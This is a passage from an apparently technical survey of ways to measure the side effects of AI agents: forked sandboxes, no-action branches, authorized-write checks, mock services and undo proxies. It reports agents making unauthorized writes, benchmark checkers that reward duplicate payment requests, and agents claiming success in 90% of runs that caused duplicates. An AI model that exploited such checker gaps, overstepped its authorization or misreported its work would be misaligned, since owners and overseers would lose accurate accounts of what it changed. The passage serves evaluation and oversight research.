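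If the filter wrongly skips an action that changed something on the server, the comparison attributes the change to the next action that gets a copy, but the list of changes for the whole task stays correct.

### Choosing steps by a score

Li and colleagues limit the number of forks with a score for each step:

$$\text{score}(t) = H_t\,(1 + 0.6\,k_t)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice, which is zero when one option has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more options. $k_t$ depends on the kind of action: 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running selected tests, 0.75 for other shell commands and 1 for editing a file. Only steps with an entropy above 0.4 qualify, and the four with the highest scores get forks.

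This method works well for training. In a sample of 300 attempts, 28% of the steps it chose were in the top 10% by difference in score, compared with 10% for random choice. One fork per attempt improved the success rate by 2.2 percentage points and four improved it by 5.3, but sixteen improved it by only 5.6.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, also fork at the steps with the highest entropy. They argue that forking where the model is confident wastes the budget, because the alternatives it generates will be nearly identical to the original action. This argument doesn't apply to measuring side effects, because the model doesn't have to generate the alternative in a no-action branch. Doing nothing differs from deleting the archives even when the model was confident about deleting them.

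The formula can rank the steps in the wrong order. Suppose the agent is unsure which log to read, with an entropy of 1.2, and fairly sure about deleting the archives, with an entropy of 0.5. Reading the log scores 1.2, while the deletion scores $0.5 \times (1 + 0.6 \times 0.75)$, or about 0.73. If the deletion's entropy falls below 0.4, it doesn't qualify.

An evaluator looking for side effects should drop $H_t$ and rank actions by what they could damage. Deletions, changes to scheduled jobs and writes outside the task's own folder would come first. This ranking can still miss harm from a command that looks routine, such as a test suite that empties a database it shares with the shop.

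### Sharing the agent's earlier actions

If the evaluator started every branch from the beginning, the agent would have to repeat its first action in branch $B_1$, its first two in $B_2$, and so on, for a total of 1,275 actions over the 51 branches. The stepwise procedure needs only 50, because each copy already includes everything the agent has done so far.

SPROUT restarted failed coding attempts partway through and solved more tasks than four fresh attempts per task did, using 32 to 52% as many tokens. Part of the token saving came from stopping as soon as one attempt succeeded, whereas the fresh attempts always ran four times.

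Sharing also makes the branches easier to compare, as He and colleagues show. Let $R$ be the final score, $s_0$ the starting state and $s_t$ the state at the fork. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s_t)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]\big)$$

The first part comes from what happens after the fork and the second from what happened before it. Branches that start from the same $s_t$ have the same past, so comparing them cancels the second part.

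The 51 branches all follow one run of the agent. If the agent would empty the orders table in one run out of ten, and this run wasn't the one, no branch will show it. Repeating the whole task is a better use of the budget here. Four more runs from the same starting snapshot, each in its own copy, add 48 sandbox-hours at a twelve-hour horizon. All five runs can share one no-action branch, which adds another 12. The total of 60 is a tenth of what the stepwise copies use for a single run.

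### Shortening the horizon

Cutting the horizon from twelve hours to fifteen minutes reduces the 600 sandbox-hours to at most 12.5. It also removes the failed backup from the results. (Moving the copies' clocks forward is another way to shorten the wait, with problems of its own.)

The evaluator can use different horizons for different branches. One no-action branch can run for the full twelve hours while the stepwise copies stop after fifteen minutes, which adds about 24.5 sandbox-hours in total. The long branch would show that the backup fails because of something the agent did, and the short ones would show what each action changed immediately. In this case, someone could probably work out the cause of the failure from the list of deleted archives.

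If the cause of a failure isn't obvious, saved snapshots can help find it. The evaluator saves a snapshot after each action, which uses only disk space until the snapshot is run. When the long comparison shows a failure, the evaluator restarts the snapshot from after action 25 with the agent idle and waits for the backup. If the backup succeeds, the cause lies in a later action, so the evaluator next tries a snapshot from the second half. For 50 actions, this search takes at most six branches, or 72 sandbox-hours.

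The search has to run one branch at a time, so if each branch needs a real twelve-hour wait, it could take three days. It also assumes that once the agent has broken the backup, the backup stays broken. If the agent broke it at action 10, repaired it at action 20 and broke it again at action 40, the search would find only one of the two breaks. A snapshot restarted the next day has also missed a day of orders, so the backup may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the agent.

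## Telling the agent's effects from random variation

Two copies of the shop's server that are identical at 14:00 will differ by 14:15 even if no agent runs in either. An evaluator who has only one no-action branch can't tell this variation from the agent's effects.

### Why identical copies drift apart

Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Containers*, went through Linux's system calls and the processor's instructions to find everything that can make the same program give different results. Ordinary Docker containers block very few of these causes. The operating system decides which thread runs next, so if two customers order at almost the same moment, order 813 may belong to one of them in the first copy and to the other in the second. Timestamps in the logs differ by a few milliseconds. Programs also get random numbers from the operating system, for instance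 to name a customer's session file, and these numbers differ between the copies.

Forking prevents some of this variation at first. A program that was already running keeps the state of its random-number generator, so both copies continue with the same numbers until they use them in a different order. Programs that start after the fork have no such shared state. Python, for example, normally picks a new hash seed each time it starts, and that seed affects the order in which it goes through a set of words, so a script that starts at 14:05 may list the same products in a different order in each copy. File systems can also list a folder's files in different orders.

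Building both copies from the same recipe would be much worse than forking. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) examined Dockerfiles, the recipes for container images. With default settings, only 2.7% of those that built successfully gave bit-for-bit identical images when rebuilt. Leftover caches, logs and packages without a fixed version caused many of the differences.

### Running a second idle copy

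The remedy is to run at least two no-action branches and measure how much they differ from each other. Software engineers have long tested new code this way. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) presents a tool that sends every request to one copy of a program running the new code and two copies running the old code. The tool reports a type of difference only if it appears between the new copy's responses and an old copy's noticeably more often than between the responses of the two old copies.

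On the server, let $B_N$ be the action branch at the horizon, $B_0^{(1)}$ to $B_0^{(m)}$ the no-action branches, and $d$ the number of files that differ. The agent's effect is then the average difference between the action branch and the no-action branches, minus the average difference among the no-action branches:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} d\big(B_N, B_0^{(i)}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} d\big(B_0^{(i)}, B_0^{(j)}\big)$$

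In this example, three no-action branches receive the same orders as the action branch. The agent has deleted 50 archives and added the weekly clean-up job. Each branch has also created 12 session files with random names, so any two branches differ by 24 of these files.

| Files that differ at 14:15 | Between no-action branches (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | Between the action branch and no-action branches 1, 2 and 3 |
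|---|---|---|
| Session files | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Logs, database files, caches | 10, 14, 12 | 11, 14, 11 |
| Old archives | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Weekly clean-up job | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Total | 34, 38, 36 | 86, 89, 86 |
| Average | 36 | 87 |

The result is 87 − 36 = 51 files, which is correct. With only the first no-action branch, the evaluator would have counted 86.

The rows matter more than the total. If the agent had also damaged the order database, the total would be the same, because the database files already differ between any two branches. To find the damage, the evaluator has to compare orders instead of files, matching them by customer, product and price and ignoring order numbers and timestamps. But the comparison can't detect changes in anything it ignores. If the agent resets the modification dates on the product images, a backup that copies only recently changed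 files will skip them, and a comparison that ignores dates won't detect the reset.

Two no-action branches may also agree by luck. Suppose some yes-or-no value on the server takes its rarer setting in a fraction $p$ of branches, with or without the agent. The evaluator wrongly attributes it to the agent if all $m$ no-action branches agree and the action branch doesn't, which has probability

$$p(1-p)^m + (1-p)\,p^m$$

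The probability of a false effect is 25% for a coin flip with two no-action branches, and Twitter gives the same figure for a random value in a response. For $p = 0.1$ it is 9% with two no-action branches and 3.5% with ten. A server with a hundred such values would produce about nine false effects with two no-action branches. Diffy avoids this problem by counting disagreements over many requests. A server at its horizon gives only one observation per branch, so the evaluator needs more branches, which take few resources to run at a fifteen-minute horizon.

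### When an average hides a serious effect

Subtracting averages works badly for rare events. The files the agent deletes might include a lock file, which stops two programs from writing to the order book at the same time. Deleting it usually does no harm, but in one branch out of twenty, two programs write at once and the shop loses 400 orders.

Suppose untouched copies differ from each other in about 30 order records. Averaged over twenty action branches, the 400 orders lost in one branch add only about 20 records to that figure, which looks like a slightly noisier server. An evaluator who runs a single action branch has a 95% chance of missing the loss, and needs 59 branches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These branches can all start from a snapshot taken just after the agent's last action, so they need no calls to the model and add about 15 sandbox-hours at the short horizon.

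An accident in a no-action branch can also hide an effect. Suppose the agent deletes 200 old orders, and one of three no-action branches crashes and loses 400 recent ones. Leaving aside the usual 30 records of variation, the no-action branches differ from one another by 267 records on average, and the action branch differs from them by 333, so the formula gives an effect of 67 records instead of 200. It is safer to list serious events separately, such as lost orders or a stopped service, and to report how many action and no-action branches had each one.

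### Reruns and injected noise

Li and colleagues had to handle random variation in Counterfactual Rollout Replay because they trained their coding agent on differences between an original run and a forked one. They ran each task's reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order, and kept the task only if the same tests passed each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one public collection and 9.4% in another. Most of the 166 tasks discarded from the first collection had tests that depended on the order of a set, random hash seeds or an unstated time zone.

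Three reruns catch frequent variation but often miss rare variation. A test that fails one time in ten gives the same result in all three runs 73% of the time. The filter also checks only whether tests pass, whereas a no-action comparison covers the server's whole state. A researcher can drop an unreliable task, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent did to a particular shop has to use that shop even if its state varies randomly.

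They also tested how much variation their method could tolerate by replacing the output in a fraction of the replayed steps with one drawn from the recorded reruns. The table shows the percentage of problems the trained agent then solved.

| Steps with a replaced output | One fork per chosen step | Average of two forks per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

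Even with 10% of outputs replaced, the agent did better than one trained without forks, which solved 33.4%. But each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the drop at 5% could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues point out that averaging more forks reduces random variation but doesn't correct a systematic error. The same holds for no-action branches. If the evaluator compares the averages of $n_A$ action branches and $n_0$ no-action branches that vary independently, the expected squared error is

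$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{n_0}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances within each group and $b$ is the systematic error. Extra no-action branches reduce only the last term. If only the no-action branches start with empty caches, for instance, the agent appears to have sped up the shop, and a hundred no-action branches would give the same wrong answer with more precision. Besides starting every branch from the same snapshot, the evaluator can look for such errors by attaching the harness to one no-action branch without ever calling the model, and checking whether that branch differs from the rest.

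### Giving both branches the same random numbers

An evaluator can also try to remove the variation at its source. DetTrace, built by Navarro Leija and colleagues, intercepts a program's requests to Linux. It supplies random numbers from a fixed seed, replaces the clock with a counter that advances each time the program reads it, and runs only one thread of a process at a time. With it, they built 12,130 Debian software packages reproducibly, at an average overhead of 3.49×. A calculation that made few requests to Linux ran less than 2% slower. Programs in the DetTrace prototype could interact only with their own files and with one another, which is enough for many coding tasks but not for a web shop. Meta (2022) later released a successor, Hermit.

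Fixed seeds can make the comparison worse. Two no-action branches with the same seed and a controlled clock are identical, so the measured variation is zero. But if programs take their random numbers from one shared sequence, a single extra request in the action branch changes the number that every later request receives. All later session names then differ from those in the no-action branches, and because there is no measured variation to subtract, all these differences count as the agent's effects.

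The solution is to tie each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) does this in a simulated back office whose tools sometimes fail at random. Whether a call fails depends on the tool, the record and how many times that tool has been called on that record. The third attempt to read order 812 therefore gets the same random number in every run, whatever else the agent has done by then.

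To see what this gains, let $\sigma_{\text{env}}^2$ be the part of the variance in an agent's score that comes from the environment's random events, and $\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$ the rest, which includes the model's own choices. The difference between the scores of two runs has variance

$$2\big(\sigma_{\text{env}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pol}}^2\big) \ \text{with separate events,} \qquad 2\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2 \ \text{with shared events.}$$

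Sakib proved this for two runs of the same agent. Between an action branch and a no-action branch, sharing random events helps only if they affect both branches in a similar way, as a burst of orders would. Less noisy comparisons also didn't clearly speed up training. Agents trained with shared tool failures succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often at the end, but the experiment missed the learning-speed target Sakib had set in advance.

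Sharing a seed has another drawback, because all branches with the same seed get the same random draws. If the lock-file accident doesn't happen with that seed, it won't appear in any of them. It is better to use several seeds, with an action branch and a no-action branch for each.

### The model's choices vary too

Fixing the environment's random numbers doesn't remove the randomness in the model's choice of words. A setting called temperature controls that randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that success rates still varied between repeated evaluations at temperature zero. They varied at least as much as at the higher temperature, and sometimes more.

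One can save and reuse the model's random numbers. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, did so for an agent that configures a simulated mobile network, to work out what would have happened had the user asked for something else. They measured error against a rerun with the new request and the same environment seed. Their method, which reused the model's random numbers and estimated the network's, had an average error of 0.15 in throughput. Running everything again with fresh randomness had an error of 0.28, even though it used the more realistic of their two simulators.

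Reusing the model's random numbers can give misleading results when the situation has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the what-if version it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Inferring the random numbers behind the first choice and reusing them makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so a cautious agent appears reckless.

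No model runs in a no-action branch, so randomness in the model's choices doesn't affect the measurement of what one finished run changed. It does matter when the evaluator skips an action and lets the agent continue, or wants to know what the agent usually does. In those cases, repeating the whole task is more reliable than trying to make the model choose the same way twice.

### Causing a change and having permission for it

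If a difference clearly exceeds the variation between idle copies, and the copies had the same treatment, the agent caused it, but it isn't necessarily a fault. The deleted archives and the weekly job both differ from the no-action branch in the same way, so you can only tell whether either is a fault from a record of what the owner authorized.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark built around such records. It has 201 tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of authorized writes, where a write is any action that changes stored data or sends something. After a run $\tau$, a program collects the successful writes $W(\tau)$ and removes the permitted ones:

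$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus \big(A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}\big)$$

$CD$ stands for collateral damage. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is what the user authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ covers only marking a message as read while handling it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a slow service. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also commented on a related internal ticket. A checker that tested only for the reply would have passed all four models.

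Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the goal. The second figure includes every run on the 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, because those tasks have no goal to check and the benchmark counts it as met. A request is ambiguous if, for example, it refers to an email from Alice and two of her emails have the same subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any write before asking counts as unauthorized, and the models made one in 38.8% of these runs. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write.

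Success rates are a poor guide to how often an agent makes unauthorized writes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three reviewers judged 106 writes without seeing SABench's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with SABench on 72 of those. In the other six, they would have allowed a write that SABench counted as unauthorized. SABench measures only whether the agent kept within its permission, so a harmless unauthorized comment counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. It does, however, record which writes outsiders can see.

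### Changes that benchmark checkers miss

Many benchmarks have no list of authorized writes and judge a run by its final state. A complete check must establish that the requested change happened (the postcondition) and that everything else stayed the same (the frame condition). Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two widely used benchmarks check the frame condition. He took correct runs, added a mistake by hand, confirmed that it appeared in the stored data, and then ran the benchmark's own checker.

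AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to request money from three colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich's edited run sent one of the requests twice, and the checker passed it because it matches new requests to the expected ones by recipient but never counts them. Another kind of task let the agent add the same song to a queue twice. The duplicates passed in all six tasks of these two kinds. Adding a check on the number of new records caught the duplicates in all six and still passed the correct runs.

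WorkArena uses business forms on a website. A script in the page detects when the agent fills in a field that isn't part of the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, and the script's warning is usually lost. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in. Running it after every step caught many of these runs, but it still missed an extra text field if the agent filled it in last.

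The checkers didn't wrongly accept any of the omissions or wrong values that Abrich planted. Since he designed the mistakes after reading the checkers' code, the counts don't show how common such gaps are. The gaps still matter for training, because three published methods train agents on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner payments, and all three would give the duplicate request full reward.

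A no-action comparison would show four payment requests that the idle copy lacks, but not that the user wanted only three. It could also miss the fourth if the evaluator removes identifiers and timestamps to correct for random variation. The two requests to the same colleague are then identical, and a comparison that merges identical records treats them as one. The comparison therefore has to count how many times each record occurs.

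Abrich suggests replacing separate checks with a single comparison between the whole final state and the expected one. If a benchmark has a reference solution, an evaluator could run it in another fork to get the expected state. The evaluator would have to apply the corrections described above to fields that vary legitimately, and use several reference branches for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

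### What each method catches

The methods have different gaps, which this table illustrates with events on the shop's server. In each case, the owner has authorized the agent to delete the old archives and nothing else.

| Event | Check against authorized writes | No-action comparison at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the archives | Permitted | Shows a difference |
| The agent adds a weekly clean-up job | Unauthorized | Shows a difference |
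| The agent publishes the customer list for two minutes, then takes it down | Unauthorized | May show nothing |
| The agent deletes temporary files that another program would have deleted by then | Unauthorized | Shows nothing |
| The backup fails because the archives are gone | Shows nothing | Shows a difference if the horizon is late enough |
| A script the agent starts damages product images | Shows nothing if it sees only the agent's tool calls | Shows a difference |

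A check against authorized writes needs no second copy of the server and isn't affected by random variation. It works well in SABench because every change goes through a tool with a known effect. On a real server, where the agent uses shell commands, the evaluator would first have to find out what each command wrote.

The two methods work best together. The evaluator can use the no-action branches to list what the agent caused, remove the authorized changes from that list, and separately check the agent's own writes for changes that it later undid or that would have happened anyway. The failed backup would stay on the list. The owner authorized the deletion that caused it, but probably didn't know that the backup needed the archives, so she has to decide whether freeing the 40 GB was worth the failed backup.

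## Why forking fails for live outside services

The comparisons so far assumed that the copy contains everything the agent can affect. That assumption fails for the web shop because it charges cards through a payment company and sends receipts through a mail provider, and forking the server doesn't copy either company's systems.

### Connections, logins and records

Xu and colleagues give an open network connection as the simplest example. Most connections use TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes sent in each direction so that both ends can track what has arrived. If the server has sent the mail provider 5,000 bytes before the fork, both copies will number their next byte 5,001. The provider can accept only one byte with that number, so at best it keeps the first to arrive and discards the other as a repeat.

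BunshinFork avoids this clash by closing the copy's connections and letting it open new ones, but logins remain a problem. The server identifies itself to the provider with a token, a secret string that the provider issued, and the original and the copy hold the same one. Some services issue a new token at each renewal and cancel the old one, so whichever renews first locks the other out.

The records behind the login exist only once, and other people are using them. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox rolls back only what is inside the sandbox, not remote changes. A restored agent can safely repeat a call to the language model or a package download, but it needs help from the service to safely repeat a write to a remote database. DAPLab also calls local checkpoints insufficient for outside services and is working on the problem with the company Veris.ai. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on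 restoring agents from checkpoints, surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

Forking in the middle of an outside request is especially risky, because the copy may never get the answer and may send the request again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in a similar position, where a request had timed out but the service was still going to carry it out. Even the strongest models, which usually checked before retrying, found nothing yet and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li also proved that checking first can't rule out duplicates unless the client knows how long a request may stay in flight. Planarian waits for the agent's own calls to finish before it takes a snapshot, but the shop's web server may still be charging a card then.

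### The network dilemma

Customers' browsers connect to only one server, so a copy receives no orders by itself. To give both branches the same orders, the evaluator has to forward each incoming request to the copy.

If the no-action copy keeps its network connection, it processes all 20 orders too. Every customer gets two receipts and may pay twice. Even without forwarded orders, any receipts waiting in the mail queue at 14:00 go out twice, because the fork copied the queue.

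The branches also write to the same accounts. If the agent deletes the shop's mailing list at the mail provider, the list disappears for both branches, so the comparison shows no difference. The copy can also harm the real shop. If the provider allows 500 messages a day, the duplicate receipts count toward that limit, and some real receipts may not go out.

Some services offer partial protection through idempotency keys. A client attaches a key to a request, and the service carries out requests with that key at most once. If both branches use the same key for the same order, the payment company charges the customer once and returns the same result to both branches, but they still share a single payment record. If the agent has changed the price in the action branch, the two requests have the same key but different amounts. The payment company Stripe, whose rules Li's simulated billing service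 follows, rejects the second request in this case. The failed payment could then appear in either branch, depending on which request arrived first.

Many services don't accept keys, and the shop can't add them on its own. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a client-side record of a request doesn't make the receiving service recognise a repeat.

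Cutting the copy's network connection protects the customers but stops the shop from working properly. The checkout can't reach the payment company, so all 20 orders fail, error messages fill the logs and receipts pile up in the queue. These failures come from the cut connection, not from the agent doing nothing, so comparing against this baseline makes the agent appear to have saved 20 orders.

Cutting both branches off from outside services would make the comparison fairer, but it would shut down the real shop if the action branch is the real server. It would also hide some side effects. For example, if the agent has broken the mail settings, neither branch sends receipts, so the two still match.

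### Using the live system as the no-action branch

In a third arrangement, the live server runs without the agent and serves as the no-action branch, while the agent works in an isolated copy. Planarian's fork allows this because the original environment keeps running.

Keeping the agent out of the live shop lets the evaluator observe what happens without it, at least up to the horizon. In that run, real customers place orders, the payment company charges them once, and nobody has to simulate the mail provider. The agent also can't damage the shop during the measurement.

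But now the action branch has no network. Its payments fail, and an evaluator who compares it directly with the live server will attribute those failures to the agent. The evaluator can correct for this with a second isolated copy in which no agent runs. Suppose the nightly backup goes to a storage company, and the evaluator compares the live server and both copies at 02:30.

| At 02:30 | Live server | Isolated copy, no agent | Isolated copy with the agent |
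|---|---|---|---|
| Old archives | present | present | gone |
| Weekly clean-up job | absent | absent | present |
| Card payments | working | failing | failing |
| Backup to the storage company | completed | failed | failed |

Comparing the live server with the agent's copy gives four differences. Comparing the two isolated copies leaves the archives and the clean-up job, which the agent did change. Let $L$ be the live server, $C_0$ the idle copy and $C_A$ the agent's copy. If the deviation measure obeys the triangle inequality, then

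$$d(C_A, L) \le d(C_A, C_0) + d(C_0, L)$$

The first term on the right is the difference the agent makes in isolation, and the second is the difference isolation itself makes. Both include some random variation. If the second term is large, the isolated shop may no longer behave much like the real one.

The correction can't recover the agent's most serious side effect, as the last row of the table shows. On a connected server, the backup would fail because the archives are gone. Here it fails in both copies because neither has a connection, so the comparison shows no difference.

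A forked copy also misses effects that depend on how people react. If the agent doubles a price in its copy of a shop, the evaluator can forward the live shop's orders to the copy, but the customers who placed them saw the old price. If the task is to answer customers' emails, an isolated copy can show what the agent tried to send but not how customers would have responded.

The owner still needs her disk space, so somebody eventually has to apply the agent's work to the live server. Xu and colleagues discuss a similar problem that arises when several agents work at once, which is what everyone else should see while one agent is trying something out. Showing only finished work keeps the shared state consistent, but merging that work can lead to conflicts that take a lot of work to resolve. Deleting the same archives on the live server is easy, but merging a reorganised customer database is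 harder if 300 customers have changed their details in the meantime. The agent could be rerun on the live server instead, but it might take different actions from the ones the evaluator checked.

Forking therefore works best as a rehearsal for tasks that stay mostly on one machine. For other tasks, the copy needs substitutes for the outside services.

### Recorded responses and a frozen package mirror

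A recording is one kind of stand-in for a live service. Li and colleagues, who built Counterfactual Rollout Replay, used two methods to give their forked coding environments the same network responses each time.

For software packages, they set up a mirror (a local copy of the package collection) and fixed every version and its metadata when they accepted a task. A fork that installs a package weeks later gets the same files, even if the publisher has since released a new version. This works because downloading a package doesn't normally change anything that other people depend on. If an evaluator gives both branches the same mirror, any difference in installed packages must come from what happened in the branches.

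A small minority of the tasks had tests that sent other web requests. For these tasks, Li and colleagues ran the reference solution once and saved each request with its response. During training, a program looked up each new request by its method (such as reading or submitting), its address and a fingerprint of its content. If it found a match, it returned the saved response. Otherwise, it reported an error, and the researchers excluded the task.

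Excluding tasks works badly for measuring side effects, although it is reasonable when there are thousands of others to train on. An idle copy of the shop mostly makes the kinds of request that the shop makes anyway, so a recording can cover many of them. The agent, however, is likely to make new requests, such as one to delete a mailing list or change a payment account. The recording has no response for these, and they are the actions an evaluator most wants to know about.

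An evaluator should keep the requests that match no recording. Each one shows that the agent tried to use an outside service in a way nobody had recorded, but it doesn't show what the service would have done. The rest of the run is less informative because the agent receives an error that the real service might not have returned.

Even a matched response can be wrong, because a recording doesn't update when the agent changes something. Suppose the agent refunds a customer and then checks the account balance. Even if both requests match the recording, the replayed balance may be the one from before the refund. The agent might reasonably conclude that the refund failed and issue it again.

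### Mock services

A mock service is a program that imitates an outside service and keeps its own records, so its balance goes down after a refund. Because it runs locally, the evaluator can fork it along with the server. The websites in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, work this way. Xu and colleagues describe each one as a self-contained container with a reset script.

Li built six mock services for posting on social media, billing, support tickets, email, data storage and software deployment. They imitate some of the inconvenient behaviour of real services. For example, a sent email doesn't appear in searches for two minutes, and one social network has no way to list earlier posts. A ledger records every effect, including those the agent later reverses, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The ledger is needed because the agents' own reports were unreliable. In 90%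 of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

A mock mail provider could record every receipt in both branches without sending any. Comparing the two logs would show which receipts exist only because of the agent.

The result depends on how closely the mock follows the real service's rules. In Li's tests, which deliberately introduced network faults, agents caused duplicates in 28% of runs when only some services accepted idempotency keys, but in 4% when every service did, with the same agents and tasks. If a mock accepts keys that the real mail provider ignores, an evaluator could therefore underestimate duplicate messages severalfold.

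Mocks also leave out the other people who use a service. A mock can show that the agent sent a customer the wrong invoice, but not whether she would have paid it.

### Databases that can branch

If the outside service is a database, it may be possible to fork the database itself. Neon and Dolt let users create a second, writable version of a database that shares unchanged data with the first. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared these and several other systems.

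Neon, a database built on PostgreSQL, keeps a log of every change. A branch shares that log up to a chosen point and then adds its own changes separately, and Neon rebuilds the data from the log when needed. Dolt stores a database as a tree and identifies each part by a fingerprint of its contents. A new branch is a pointer to the top of the tree, and changing a record replaces only the part that contains it and the parts above it.

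Unlike recordings and mocks, either system gives the no-action branch a private copy of the real records, which can change independently. If the agent deletes 500 customers in its branch, they remain in the other. Dolt can also efficiently list the differences between two branches, so an evaluator can see which orders or customers differ. Neon had no such function in Ang and colleagues' comparison, so an evaluator using it would have to export the tables and compare them.

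Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because it starts a new computing instance for each branch. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. A comparison with a few branches should be manageable on either database, but the evaluator should put both histories on new branches from the same point so that reads are equally slow in both.

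The database branch must also come from the same instant as the server's snapshot, which the evaluator can ensure by pausing the shop's writes while taking both.

When other people use a database during a test, their changes go to the main version, and the evaluator has to forward them to the branches. Ang and colleagues tested one task at a time with nobody else using the database, but a shop's customers and staff write to the shop's database all day. More fundamentally, only a database's operator can make it branchable. The shop can move its own orders to Neon or Dolt, but it can't branch the payment company's accounts. Xu and colleagues suggest that services could offer versions built for forking, in which each branch writes to its own copy of a record, much as Amazon's S3 storage can keep old versions of a file.

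Until then, an evaluator has to combine methods. For the shop, each copy could have its own branch of the orders database and its own mocks of the payment and mail companies, while both use the same frozen package mirror. The evaluator could then measure changes to the shop's own data well, but messages and charges only up to the point where they would have left the shop.

### Planarian's proxy and compensating actions

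When a service can't branch, a client may still be able to undo what it did there. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long database job into smaller transactions. If the job stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. For example, a refund compensates for a charge.

Planarian applies the idea to agents' calls to remote services. Its proxy is a program between the harness and the service, and in the prototype by Guo and colleagues it handles changes to SQL databases. For each call:

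1. The proxy checks whether it knows how to undo the change. If not, it refuses the call before anything happens.
2. It adds one database command before the agent's own and one after. The first saves the data that the change will affect, and the second saves the keys that identify the affected rows.
3. The database runs all three commands as a single transaction, so the change can't take effect without the information needed to undo it.
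4. After the change succeeds, the proxy adds the undo action to a log.

To return to an earlier snapshot, Planarian runs the logged undo actions in reverse order and restores the local files and processes. If the agent has changed 30 prices and added two products, the proxy restores the old prices from the saved rows and deletes the new products by their keys. Calls through the proxy took 1.3 times as long as direct ones. Across 50 database tasks, managing local and remote state together increased total time by 3%.

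Undoing changes is useful for recovering from mistakes, but it doesn't provide a no-action branch. If a service can only undo changes, Planarian bars forked sandboxes from using that service's proxy, because two branches writing to the same records would interfere with each other. The forked shop therefore loses its connection to the service and breaks down as described above.

Refusing calls also changes what the evaluator measures. The prototype cannot undo an email, so it refuses the call when an agent would have written to every customer. This makes the shop safer, but the run no longer shows what the agent would have done without the proxy.

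An evaluator can't get a fair comparison by letting the agent work on a database from 14:00 to 14:15, undoing its changes and then leaving the database alone until 14:30, because different orders arrive in the two periods. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write, which is untrue of an open shop.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian needs compensating actions to exist and succeed, and that no such system removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service. Suitable actions may be rare. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 31 as fully restorable, 18 as open to compensation at a limited cost, and 115 as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance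 and agreed with the draft on only 75, but most of his changes rated the tool as harder to reverse.

### Why undoing is not a second history

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. A proxy can help with the first two but has no control over the third.

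Even when the records match the starting state again, the undo may have destroyed other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Removing only the agent's edit preserved that work, but this method had to leave the file alone when both had changed the same line. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its original state but also deleted that person's row.

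Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, cautions that compensation doesn't necessarily return data to its original state. It can't do so after an agent has sent messages. Suppose the agent mistakenly tells 300 customers that their orders are cancelled, then sends each of them a correction. The customers have now received 600 messages, compared with none in the no-action branch. By a measure that counts messages, the correction doubles the agent's impact, even though sending it was right. Deleting all 600 messages from the shop's sent folder would make the mail records match the no-action branch, but the customers would still have read them, and some may already have bought the same thing elsewhere.

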